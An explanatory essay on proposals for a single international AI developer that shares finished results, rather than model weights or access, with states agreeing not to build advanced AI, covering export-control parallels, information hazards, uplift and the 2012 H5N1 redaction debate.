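# Sharing what an international AI monopoly produces instead of sharing the AI

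## The proposal: one international AI developer that shares its results

Output-only sharing is a proposed way to compensate states that agree not to build advanced artificial intelligence. One international body would develop the most capable AI systems, and every other government and company would stay below an agreed level of capability. In return, states would receive the systems' finished results, such as protein structures, drug candidates, new materials, mathematical proofs, software repairs and forecasts, but not the systems themselves. No such body exists, and the idea has to be assembled from proposals, most of which also offer states other things.

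An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*, which a computer adjusts during training until the program does its task well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model, copy it or retrain it for another purpose. Someone with only *access* to a model can put questions to it, usually over a network, but the model stays on its owner's machines, and the owner can monitor, limit or cut off its use. An *output* is something the model has already made, which a person can use without using the model. *Narrow* AI does one kind of task, such as reading medical scans, while a *general-purpose* system handles many. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a system that could do most or all of the economically valuable work that people do. The *monopoly developer* is the one body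 that a treaty would permit to build AI above the agreed level.

### Why some authors want a single developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, object to governance schemes that evaluate a system only after its developer has finished it. They argue that a system may improve quickly during training, so an overseer has to be present throughout training and able to stop it. They infer that the world needs one centralised facility and a moratorium everywhere else. This doesn't quite follow, because constant oversight could in principle cover several sites, and they also allow for a small network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead of a single building.

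A different argument, and to my eye-level reader perhaps the sturdier one, concerns inspection.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case of major powers accepting limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They also point out that if states keep their own AI programmes under agreed limits, inspectors must tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones inside each state's data centres. Under a monopoly, outsiders would only need to check that nobody else holds the essential inputs, chiefly advanced chips.

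The precedent is American. In 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed putting all uranium and thorium, including the mines, under an international authority, on the grounds that a system of inspection would not provide security. The plan failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that the body in a modern version might seize power for itself, or that a group of states might capture it and shut the others out of its benefits. They do not recommend this approach over the alternatives, and think it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

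In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill favours at least a short-term monopoly because a developer without close rivals could slow down, or pause for a few months, when AI begins to accelerate AI research, and could more easily protect its model weights. He weighs these benefits against bureaucracy, reduced innovation and the danger of concentrated power.

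Other international plans work differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require all parties to prohibit the development of superintelligence, with no developer exempt. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) would have countries outside the United States and China pool their talent and data to keep up with the frontier, so the competition would continue. Under the monopoly, one developer keeps building while almost everyone else stops, which gives the states that stop a claim on that developer.

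States lose a lot by forgoing dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military value, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect excluded states to protest unless someone compensates them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get help with civil nuclear energy. MacAskill argues that sharing benefits also protects the project, because a state that gains from the arrangement has less reason to steal model weights, race or threaten the project. Limits on AI also mean lost progress, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) connects this loss with the fact that most proposed broad limits are meant to end eventually. Having a monopoly developer share its results is an attempt to keep some of the benefits while the limits last.

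### The MAGIC proposal

The fullest early version is the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues call MAGIC, which would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. *Taking control* (2023) contains the same design, again as the world's only AGI project.

Only MAGIC could train models with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of a training run's size). Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. Later they would track specialised chips and refuse to export them, or the equipment for making them, to states that had not signed or did not comply. The paper describes computation as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and the limit would have to fall as better algorithms achieve more with each operation. Development of narrow systems for work such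 as medical imaging or fraud detection would continue outside the consortium.

Because of its focus on safety, MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of the largest ones of 2023 and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. It would first try to build provably safe systems that match existing capabilities, and only then expand those capabilities slowly. Without proof of safety, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The proposal acknowledges that such designs lacked substantial empirical support.

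Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Specialised hardware would stay off the internet. Scientists' work would be compartmentalised, and they would undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring and sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment. The site would be somewhere neutral, perhaps a country like Singapore.

MAGIC would be collective in that it would rest on an international treaty open to all countries, with a mechanism for distributing the benefits of its research equitably among members. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first outputs to be scientific breakthroughs that extend the achievements of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They also give medical examples, such as a cure for cancer. They expect this because the consortium can start with narrow systems aimed at particular scientific problems.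 Someone would have to verify that each output posed no safety risk before its release, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify who would do this or by what test. They warn that some findings about safer AI could strengthen other people's models, so research would need vetting too.

Their case for equal distribution is that once a result exists, giving it to one more state costs little or nothing. A hundred governments can use the same protein structure without any of them having less of it, whereas a chip or a dollar given to one government is unavailable to the others. So the members could avoid the argument over shares that dividing money or hardware would start.

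However, members that can receive results for free can also pass them on for free, which weakens the clause as an incentive to join. A state outside the treaty might get the benefit without accepting the moratorium. MAGIC could restrict circulation, but results shared only with members are harder to present as a gift to humanity. Governments may not want open circulation anyway. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the possibility that states will treat scientific discoveries as strategic assets and withhold them from one another.

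The permission for narrow AI creates a second difficulty. If a state may build its own narrow scientific systems below the computing limit, it could make some of these discoveries without MAGIC. The consortium then adds only what the state would not have found or bought by itself. That might be a lot, since MAGIC would have the bigger training runs and, its proponents hope, the best researchers. But AlphaFold does not show this, because it came from an ordinary company in a competitive field.

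Sharing outputs is also only the first stage of the offer. Once narrow systems had automated research in their domains, the consortium would move to general-purpose AI if MAGIC's systems seemed safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the general-purpose systems to automate a large fraction of economic work. If member states deployed them, the profits would also need to be distributed equitably. A state that signed would therefore have reason to expect money later, and perhaps the use of powerful systems.

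That date is not guaranteed. MAGIC would stop whenever it could not prove a system safe, so its members might remain in the first stage for decades. This is a good reason to examine outputs as an offer in their own right, even though the MAGIC paper does not propose them as a permanent substitute for everything else. The paper argues that states would have strong incentives to join even without access to the internal research, citing economic benefits and greater global safety. It does not address whether governments could be persuaded to accept the moratorium.

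### Where outputs fit among the ways of sharing AI

Researchers use the term *benefit sharing* for efforts to widen international access to what AI makes possible. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a detailed classification in 2025. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three options, which correspond roughly to stages in the making and selling of AI:

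- **Resources:** the computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods that go into a model.
- **Access:** the use of a finished model through an application, through a programming interface (API) that lets other software query it, or by downloading openly published weights.
- **Proceeds:** money from AI, in the form of cash transfers, company shares or payments from a global fund.

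A protein structure predicted by an AI system does not belong under any of these. It exists once the model has run but before anyone has profited from it. The closest match in the classification is a box on access for sustainable development and public goods, which cites AI's promise for scientific breakthroughs and suggests prizes, advance purchase commitments and a global fund to encourage useful applications. But the box is listed under access, and most of its suggestions concern building or using AI applications. A government can keep using an application for diagnosing crop disease on new cases, while a list of resistant crop genes gives it only the information on the list.

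Elsewhere, the same work mentions sharing outputs, though not under a separate heading. Dennis and colleagues write that leading AI states could promise money and "useful technologies" to states that refrain from risky development. They also give an example from outside AI that closely resembles output-only sharing. The United States gives other governments, including China, data from its space surveillance to prevent satellite collisions, but keeps the sensors to itself.

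The omission is understandable, because outputs such as new drugs or materials become a separate diplomatic offer only when one developer holds all the advanced AI systems and has decided not to share them. When several AI companies compete, these outputs are ordinary products, and people who worry about their distribution can talk about prices and patents. Other scenarios also leave out shared outputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which China accepts a slow American AI programme under verification and might benefit from the previous generation of models or directly from American growth.

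The classification mainly helps show which problems sharing outputs might avoid. Wider access brings a risk of misuse, and Dennis and colleagues note that some forms of access make it practically impossible to recall capabilities once they have spread widely. Money is flexible, but the recipient can spend it on AI resources. An output is more specific than access or money. Sharing outputs also does the least for technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop and regulate technology for itself, which is one of the main reasons states ask for benefit sharing.

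### MacAskill's package for non-members

MacAskill proposes a smaller group, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Other countries, including China, could join by investing. The treaty would require approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's threshold. MacAskill describes the scheme as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics.

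Most states would probably begin outside this club. Under the Forethought proposal, a non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained models above the threshold without permission and has not committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The main benefits of good standing are cheap but restricted API access to the project's models, trade in AI-related and AI-generated products, a promise that the project won't use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and a share in 10% of the project's equity. MacAskill would divide half of that equity equally among countries and the other half by population. Countries not in good standing would lose all of these benefits and any AI-related trade.

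Each country's share of the equity would be small. If 180 countries qualified, the half split equally would give each of them about 0.03% of the project, and a country with 1% of their combined population would get another 0.05%. How much that is worth depends on how much of the world economy the project ends up earning. The proposal lists influence over the project's decisions as a benefit for members only.

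Under MacAskill's plan, the project would own the intellectual property in its work and sell its outputs, so a non-member that wanted a new drug would pay for it. MAGIC would instead distribute its discoveries to all members. However, MacAskill's plan would also give non-members some use of the models from the beginning and a claim on profits. Neither plan would limit states to outputs alone.

Output-only sharing keeps only the element that both plans include, because weights and access may be too dangerous to hand over. Whether it could work depends on which outputs are safe to share and whether states would settle for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a broader question about any non-proliferation regime, which is whether people can enjoy the benefits of AI without a transfer of the technology or its risky inputs. They think this can't be answered for now, and expect countries to resist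 the restrictions if the answer is no. Safety and states' demands may also conflict, since the results that governments want most could be the ones that a cautious developer would least like to release.

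## The difference between an output and a capability

A capability is the power to produce new results of some kind at will, either by having a model that does the work or by knowing how to do it. An output is one finished result. If an AI system designs a battery, the design is an output, while being able to design the next battery, say for a colder climate or with a cheaper metal, is a capability.

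An output can also be a capability, because "output" describes where a thing came from and "capability" describes what its holder can do with it. Suppose the monopoly developer's system writes a small program that designs batteries. The program is an output because it is a finished result that runs without the system that wrote it, but it also lets anyone who receives it design batteries. A treaty that simply required the developer to share its outputs would force it to hand over the program. An offer to share only outputs therefore needs a way to sort them by what they let people do.

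The answer also depends on the recipient, since a country without a battery industry can do little with the design. A country that has one can turn the design into a product, and its engineers may work out why the design is good and improve on it.

### Seven things a developer could share

The table below lists what the developer could share, from a finished good to model weights, roughly in order of how much power each gives the recipient. The columns show who chooses the question the AI works on, whether the recipient can produce the next result alone (another copy of the same thing does not count), and whether the developer can cut off the supply afterwards.

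| What the recipient gets | Who chooses the question? | Can the recipient produce the next result alone? | Can the developer cut off the supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A finished good, ready for use | The developer | No | Yes, once stocks run out |
| 2. A design for one good | The developer | No, only more copies | No |
| 3. A published database of many results | The developer | No | Only future additions |
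| 4. A method for making or finding things of one kind | The recipient, within the method's range | Yes, within that range | No |
| 5. A commissioned output, which the developer produces on request | The recipient, if the developer agrees | No | Yes, apart from results already delivered |
| 6. Supervised access to a model | The recipient, within the developer's limits | No, only through the connection | Yes |
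| 7. Model weights | The recipient | Yes, with enough computers | No |

For weights, all three answers favour the recipient. For other items, the tests can give conflicting results. Nobody can withdraw a published database once other people have copies, but it contains only answers to questions its makers had already put to the model. Supervised access lets a state ask new questions, but the developer can end it within hours. The table ranks access higher because new answers are usually more useful to a state than old ones. Someone mainly worried about an irreversible mistake could reasonably rank access below the database, and certainly below the method.

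The possibility of a cut-off is a safeguard for the developer but a threat to the recipient. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the problems of benefit sharing, since a powerful provider could push a weaker state into policies against its interests. A state whose hospitals rely on the provider's model has more to lose from a dispute than one that has downloaded a database.

### A vaccine for a new disease

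Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading and the monopoly developer's model designs a vaccine against it. The vaccine uses messenger RNA, a molecule that gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making one harmless piece of the virus, so the immune system learns to recognise the virus.

The developer could send doses. A government could then vaccinate people, but it would need another shipment if the virus changed. Doses are also scarce, unlike information, so the members would go back to arguing over shares.

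The developer could instead publish the **sequence**, the string of a few thousand chemical letters that specifies the RNA, which is short enough to email. A state with a suitable factory could then make as many doses as it liked indefinitely, but a state without one would gain very little. Competent scientists could probably adapt the sequence by hand to a slightly changed virus, so sharing even a single design may give recipients a little capability.

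A database might hold vaccine designs, prepared before any outbreak, for every known virus in a family. If one of those viruses caused the next epidemic, a state with the database would be as well placed as a state with the model. The state with the model would have an advantage only if the epidemic came from a virus the database didn't cover.

The **manufacturing process** is a method for making the RNA, purifying it, enclosing it in tiny particles of fat, keeping it stable and testing each batch. Much of this stays the same when the sequence changes, so a state that had learned the process could also make vaccines its own scientists designed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued bitterly about the difference between receiving doses and being able to make them. The process and the sequence are also more valuable together, since a state with both can supply itself.

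With a **request service**, a health ministry would send the genome of a changed virus and the developer would return a new sequence. As long as the service ran well, a state that also had a factory and the process would be about as safe from epidemics as if it owned the model. However, it would rely on the developer's goodwill, and the developer could refuse a request that looked suspicious, such as one about a virus nobody had found in nature.

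Under **supervised access**, the state's scientists would question the model themselves. They could try hundreds of variants, follow up a strange result and ask questions the developer's staff had not thought of. The staff could watch and intervene.

Finally, the state could receive the **weights** of the design model. It could then design vaccines privately for as long as it wanted, and retrain the model for other work. The weights of a model built only for vaccine design would mostly give the state that ability, but the weights of a general-purpose system would also give it everything else the system could do.

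### When a request service becomes access

The distinction between outputs and capabilities is weakest for commissioned outputs. In a slow version of the service, a ministry requests a design in writing, a committee discusses the request, staff run the model, and experts check the result. The ministry receives the design three weeks later without using the model itself.

Suppose recipients complain about the wait. The developer replaces the committee with an online form and the experts with an automatic filter, and answers every permitted request within a minute. An official at the ministry now types a question and reads the reply. The developer may still call this a request service, but it has become supervised access, and it would be hard to say which change made it so.

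Speed matters because each answer in research shapes the next question. An investigation that takes a hundred rounds would last almost six years at three weeks a round, but less than two hours at a minute a round. A state can have a few problems solved through the slow service, but it needs the fast one to run a research programme.

Volume also matters because a state that expects a refusal can break its question into harmless-looking pieces and ask them separately. A reviewer who sees all of a state's requests might notice the pattern, at least while there are few requests, but two states could divide the pieces between them. Enough answers might also let the recipient train its own model, which is called distillation.

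The difference between sharing outputs and giving access matters little for theft or permanent loss of control, because under both arrangements the developer keeps the weights, a record of every request and the power to stop. But the reason for offering outputs instead of access was that the developer would know what it was releasing. With a fast, automatic service, it no longer knows, so it takes on the misuse risks of access while telling everyone, perhaps including itself, that it shares only results.

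The developer could avoid the problem by refusing all commissions, but recipients would then get answers only to questions that interested the developer. A government that mainly needed help with a disease in local goats, for example, might wait a long time for it. States would also have less reason to give up advanced AI if they could not request what they needed.

It seems more workable to keep commissions and limit them by rules that outsiders can check. The treaty could list the kinds of result that states may request, cap the number of requests, and require a person to review each one alongside the state's earlier requests. The developer could send only the final result, without the intermediate steps. Careful review is practical at low volume. If 190 states each sent fifty requests a year and each request took an expert two days, the developer would need fewer than ninety full-time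 reviewers. If each state sent fifty a day, the developer would need many thousands and would probably give in to the pressure to automate the reviews.

These rules would be hardest to keep in an emergency. Three weeks is a long time in an epidemic, and governments would demand exceptions just when refusing them would look cruel. The developer might set up a faster channel for declared emergencies and close it afterwards, although emergency powers often outlast the emergency.

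### How export controls draw the line

Governments already separate products from the power to make them, because they want their companies to sell machines abroad without also selling the know-how. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of dual-use items. Its Commerce Control List has ten subject categories, such as electronics and marine equipment. BIS divides each category into the same five groups:

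- equipment, assemblies and components
- test, inspection and production equipment
- materials
- software
- technology

A machine, the equipment for making it and the knowledge of how to make it can therefore have separate entries with separate licensing rules.

BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions section of the export regulations, defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installation and repair. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking. "Development" covers the stages before serial production, such as design research and prototype testing, while "production" covers manufacture, assembly and quality control.

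According to eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, a continuously updated online copy of the list, the regulations also generally let a seller supply the minimum information needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a product whose export is permitted. That minimum excludes information for developing or producing the product. Output-only sharing would apply much the same rule to AI, giving the recipient the result and enough explanation to use it safely.

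An even closer parallel is what BIS calls *build-to-print technology*. This is information that lets a capable manufacturer make or repair an item from engineering drawings, without the supplier's help and without learning the design methods or the detailed manufacturing know-how. It corresponds to the second row of the table, a design for one good. The definition refers to an "inherently capable end user", which implies that drawings are of little use to someone who can't build from them.

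Another definition suggests how to handle mixed packages of information. The controls apply to technology that is *required* for a controlled product, meaning only the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In the regulations' example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Techniques A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E gets it to 400, so only D and E count as required. A monopoly developer could apply the same test to a scientific result and its supporting notes, and withhold the part that would let a recipient produce the next result.

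In the eCFR, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has an entry for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with a licence requirement for every destination. The entry is in the technology group, although a model might look more like software. This fits the view of weights as a capability, since a holder needs them to produce new results. The entry exempts weights that their owner has published, and it covers only the weights, not the model's answers.

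The entry's practical force is doubtful, however. It came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, recorded that the Commerce Department had announced it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The entry was still in the online copy of the list in August 2026.

The law offers less help with commissioned outputs, which are really a service, because none of the five groups covers services. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS did warn cloud companies about helping certain foreign-headquartered customers train models above the threshold, but its reason was that the weights might then leave the country, so its concern was still with what the customer would end up holding. The separate American rules for arms exports do cover "defense services", so there is a precedent for regulating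 help as well as objects. BIS also restricts the re-export of some foreign-made *direct products*, which are the immediate results of using some technology or software. A model's outputs seem to fit the wording of that definition, though any particular restriction might still not cover them.

In one case, the list restricts an ability but allows people to share its results. It controls technology for developing intrusion software, which people use to break into computers, but exempts *vulnerability disclosure*, the reporting of a security flaw to those responsible for fixing it. A researcher can therefore report a particular flaw to those people without a licence under that entry.

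The list includes many finished goods, such as firearms, so the regulations don't simply treat goods as safe and knowledge as dangerous. The rules are looser for medical equipment containing controlled parts, unless those parts are controlled for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological reasons. The groups help officials describe what is leaving the country, but officials still have to judge separately how much harm it could do.

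### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Michel Justen made a different distinction in 2024, when he considered how the United States might use the gains from AI to win international agreements. He defined *benefit-sharing* as giving another state something derived from AI without significantly changing the balance of power between provider and recipient, whereas *power-sharing* does change that balance. His examples of power-sharing include the weights of the most advanced models, offensive military technology and a veto over important decisions about AI development. He classed monitored access to a model as benefit-sharing, but unmonitored access to the most powerful models as power-sharing.

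He drew the distinction because benefits may not be enough to persuade a country to make a large concession. If China stopped its most advanced AI development in exchange for benefits alone, it might fear that the United States would later break the agreement, keep control of a powerful technology and leave China with little in return.

Justen admits that the line is blurred. Money is an ordinary benefit, but a very large payment that the provider cannot take back begins to look like power. Outputs can also give power. A country that receives a design for a much better missile defence may be unable to produce another, but that one design could upset a nuclear balance that depends on each side's missiles getting through. Justen lists missile defence among the possible benefits, but also warns that sharing it could undermine deterrence. Conversely, a small model for reading chest X-rays is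 a capability with little military value. A vote on the developer's board is neither an output nor a capability in the sense used here, but it may give its holder more power than either.

A rule that restricts sharing to outputs limits what recipients can go on to make by themselves, but it does not guarantee that the outputs are harmless. A single output can be decisive even if it does not lead to another.

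Justen's definition also compares the recipient with the provider, which suits a national government sharing with its rivals. An international monopoly developer would have to think more about the balance among the recipients. If it gave two hostile neighbours the same design for a missile defence, and only one had the factories to build it, equal sharing would shift power towards that one.

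## When sharing an output passes on dangerous capability

A developer that shares only outputs still has to decide which are safe to share. The usual measure is *uplift*, which is how much more likely someone is to succeed at something with the output than without it. A recipe for a poison that anyone can find in a library gives almost no uplift, however deadly the poison is. An unremarkable table of measurements might give a lot to a laboratory that was stuck without it. The danger depends on who receives the output and what they already have, as well as on what it contains.

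### Dangerous data and dangerous ideas

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues the ways this can happen but doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

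A *data hazard* comes from something specific, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough, because imitators then know their effort won't be wasted.

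Data is easier to withhold than an idea. Suppose the monopoly developer's AI designs a battery that stores three times as much energy as existing ones, using a class of materials that chemists had dismissed. The developer could keep the formula secret and ship sealed batteries, but battery chemists would still learn from its announcement which materials to investigate. If the AI designed a weapon instead, the developer would have to hide that the design existed, which is difficult for an international body whose members want to know what it is doing.

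Bostrom also describes an *attention hazard*, in which drawing attention to facts that are already public helps people who want to do harm. They have many methods to choose from and don't know which would work best, so a hint can save them a long search. He adds that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary may infer that whatever someone is hiding is valuable. This is a particular problem for commissioned outputs. If the developer answers 99 questions about a family of viruses and refuses the hundredth, the ministry that asked learns something from the refusal. The developer could announce in advance that it refuses whole classes of question, but it would then turn down many harmless requests.

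### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Information that helps an attacker may also help someone stop the attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which effect is larger. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw normally publish it once the software's maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought those arguments might not apply to AI.

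According to Shevlane and Dafoe, what attackers gain depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. It also depends on whether they can use it, since they may not understand the research, or it may be only a small part of what they need. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to have discovered it.

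The same considerations apply to defenders, who also need an effective defence to exist and to reach everyone at risk. This is easier with software, because programmers can often write a repair within weeks and send it out automatically. It is harder with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Defence is harder still in nuclear engineering, because the design for a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

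A monopoly would change some of these answers. Scientists often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence even for ordinary research, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". The defence would be false for much of the monopoly developer's work, because nobody else would be allowed to build an AI that could find the result.

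The Goldilocks zone would also move up towards more capable actors. A first-rate weapons laboratory gains little from most published papers, since it could have done the work itself. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with an "Einstein case", where only a handful of people in the world could have produced the knowledge, so even very capable readers gain from it. If the developer's AI were far ahead of human scientists, many of its outputs would be Einstein cases. The states with the best weapons laboratories might then get the largest uplift, and they are also the states whose consent the treaty would need most.

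This framework covers only effects on misuse. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, it leaves out the other benefits of sharing research, such as cures and economic growth. A developer could reasonably release a result that helped attackers slightly more than defenders if it also saved a great many lives.

### Five questions about an output

A developer can turn these ideas into questions to ask before each release:

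1. Is the output itself harmful when someone uses it?
2. Does it remove the hardest step towards some harm?
3. Does it reveal a method that works on other targets?
4. Does it become dangerous in bulk, though each item is harmless?
5. Can defenders use it sooner than attackers?

One question is whether an output could be used to cause harm without further invention, as with the design of a toxic molecule or a working program for breaking into computers. This includes uses that the developer never intended. Since even a kitchen knife can be used to hurt someone, the treaty would have to set a threshold for how much harm is too much, presumably in terms of how many people one user could hurt.

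An output can add the most danger by helping with the hardest step. Suppose a group must complete four steps to build a weapon, and its chances of completing each are 90%, 80%, 50% and 2%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is about 0.7%. An output that makes the 90% step certain raises the total only to 0.8%. An output that lifts the 2% step to 50% raises the total to 18%, which is 25 times the original chance.

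Real steps are rarely independent, and people can try again after failing. But a reviewer still needs to know which step is stopping each recipient. A small group of amateurs might be unable to do the laboratory work, while a state with good laboratories might lack only the design. An output that was harmless last year because another step was impossible may also become dangerous once a later output solves that step.

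**Transferable methods.** The reviewer also checks whether an output would give the recipient a capability. Withholding the working notes may not prevent this, so the reviewer has to consider whether an expert could reconstruct the method from the result, as a good specialist sometimes can. Some outputs can't be separated from their methods. A mathematical proof consists of its reasoning, which could be dangerous if it helps to break codes. A finding about how to train AI more cheaply is itself a method, and it may work on many models.

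Outputs that are harmless individually can be dangerous in bulk. One report on which buildings share a power line is of little use to a saboteur, but a complete set for a country shows where to cut the power. A large collection of answers also makes distillation easier.

Volume is also a problem because reviewers make mistakes. Even fifty requests a year from each of 190 states, a volume low enough for careful review to be practical, would mean 9,500 outputs a year. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing something catastrophic that the reviewer had missed, the chance of at least one such release in a year would be about 61%, even though each decision would have looked very safe. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about the whole field helps here too, since it requires the developer to judge a policy of releasing things of this kind instead of one release.

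Unlike a scientist with a paper to publish, the developer can choose to release defences first. It could distribute a vaccine before publishing the research on the virus, or send a software fix to the maker before anyone else hears of the flaw. This only works if a defence exists and people can adopt it quickly. It is also less reassuring when the recipients are governments, since the health ministry that defends against a disease and the army that might use it as a weapon may belong to the same state.

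Adding the answers into a score wouldn't make much sense. If using an output could do enough harm, that alone could be reason not to share it. In other cases, a head start for defenders can outweigh a bad answer to another question. For example, the details of a software flaw may remove an attacker's hardest step, but they are nearly worthless to the attacker if everyone has already installed the fix.

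### Is skill the real bottleneck?

Some people would say that the hardest step in using almost any scientific output is getting the equipment and the *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. If they are right, written knowledge alone confers little capability, and the developer could share designs fairly freely.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a related claim with people in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks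 in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories commonly use this virus in gene therapy research.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

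The models did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the people who had them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and people with the models generally got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that language models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered that chance somewhat or more than doubled it. The team had not planned this analysis and turned to it because so few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight.

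Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn handwork best by watching someone do it. But the models also often gave the wrong genetic sequences and materials for assembling DNA, so some of the difficulty came from bad advice rather than a lack of manual skill.

The trial was also too small for the success rates it ended up with. Experts had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. The internet group's actual rate was much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer systems for biology make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

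The trial also can't show how much a finished design adds, which matters for output-only sharing. Both groups were given the genetic sequences they had to assemble, and only the advice differed. The result does suggest that a design was far from enough for novices, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks in the time available, even with the sequences, a stock of materials and a fully equipped laboratory.

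But a state weapons programme can hire people with decades of practice, who may lack only the design. The developer might also share outputs that reduce the need for skill, such as a simpler procedure or plans for a machine that does the handwork. So the claim about skill gives some reassurance about terrorists and lone amateurs reading a published design, but much less about the states that would be the developer's main recipients.

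### The bird flu papers

Scientists and officials nearly tried a form of output-only sharing in 2011 and 2012, when they considered publishing two dangerous results without the methods. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which are often used to study how flu might behave in humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

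The US government, which had helped fund both teams, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011 the government announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Board members called this unprecedented in the life sciences. In Bostrom's terms, the journals would have published the idea and withheld the data. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) collects the official statements.

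The government also promised to build a secure system that would give the full text to people with a legitimate need for it. Health laboratories wanted to look for the specific mutations in wild viruses, so the redaction would remove much of what was useful along with what was dangerous. The journal editors would consider publishing the shortened papers only if the relevant scientists could get the rest.

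No such system appeared in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They could not work out how to choose the recipients, who would be in charge, or how to keep the details confidential among so many people in different countries. Some added that a knowledgeable scientist could easily fill in the missing details, because the teams had used familiar methods. The participants concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the information.

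A monopoly developer might do better on the last point. If its AI reached a result by a method that no outside specialist knew, deleting that method would withhold more than deletion did in 2012. The developer could also agree on the rules for restricted access before the first hard case instead of inventing them in a few weeks.

It would also need to settle the law. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that basic research is normally exempt from export controls if scientists share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit who could read their work, they lost that exemption, and both American and Dutch controls applied. Foreign experts at the board's next meeting needed special licences to read the revised papers and had to hand back their copies. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told the reporter that officials had said they could not set up a system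 to give only some people access. The board therefore had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

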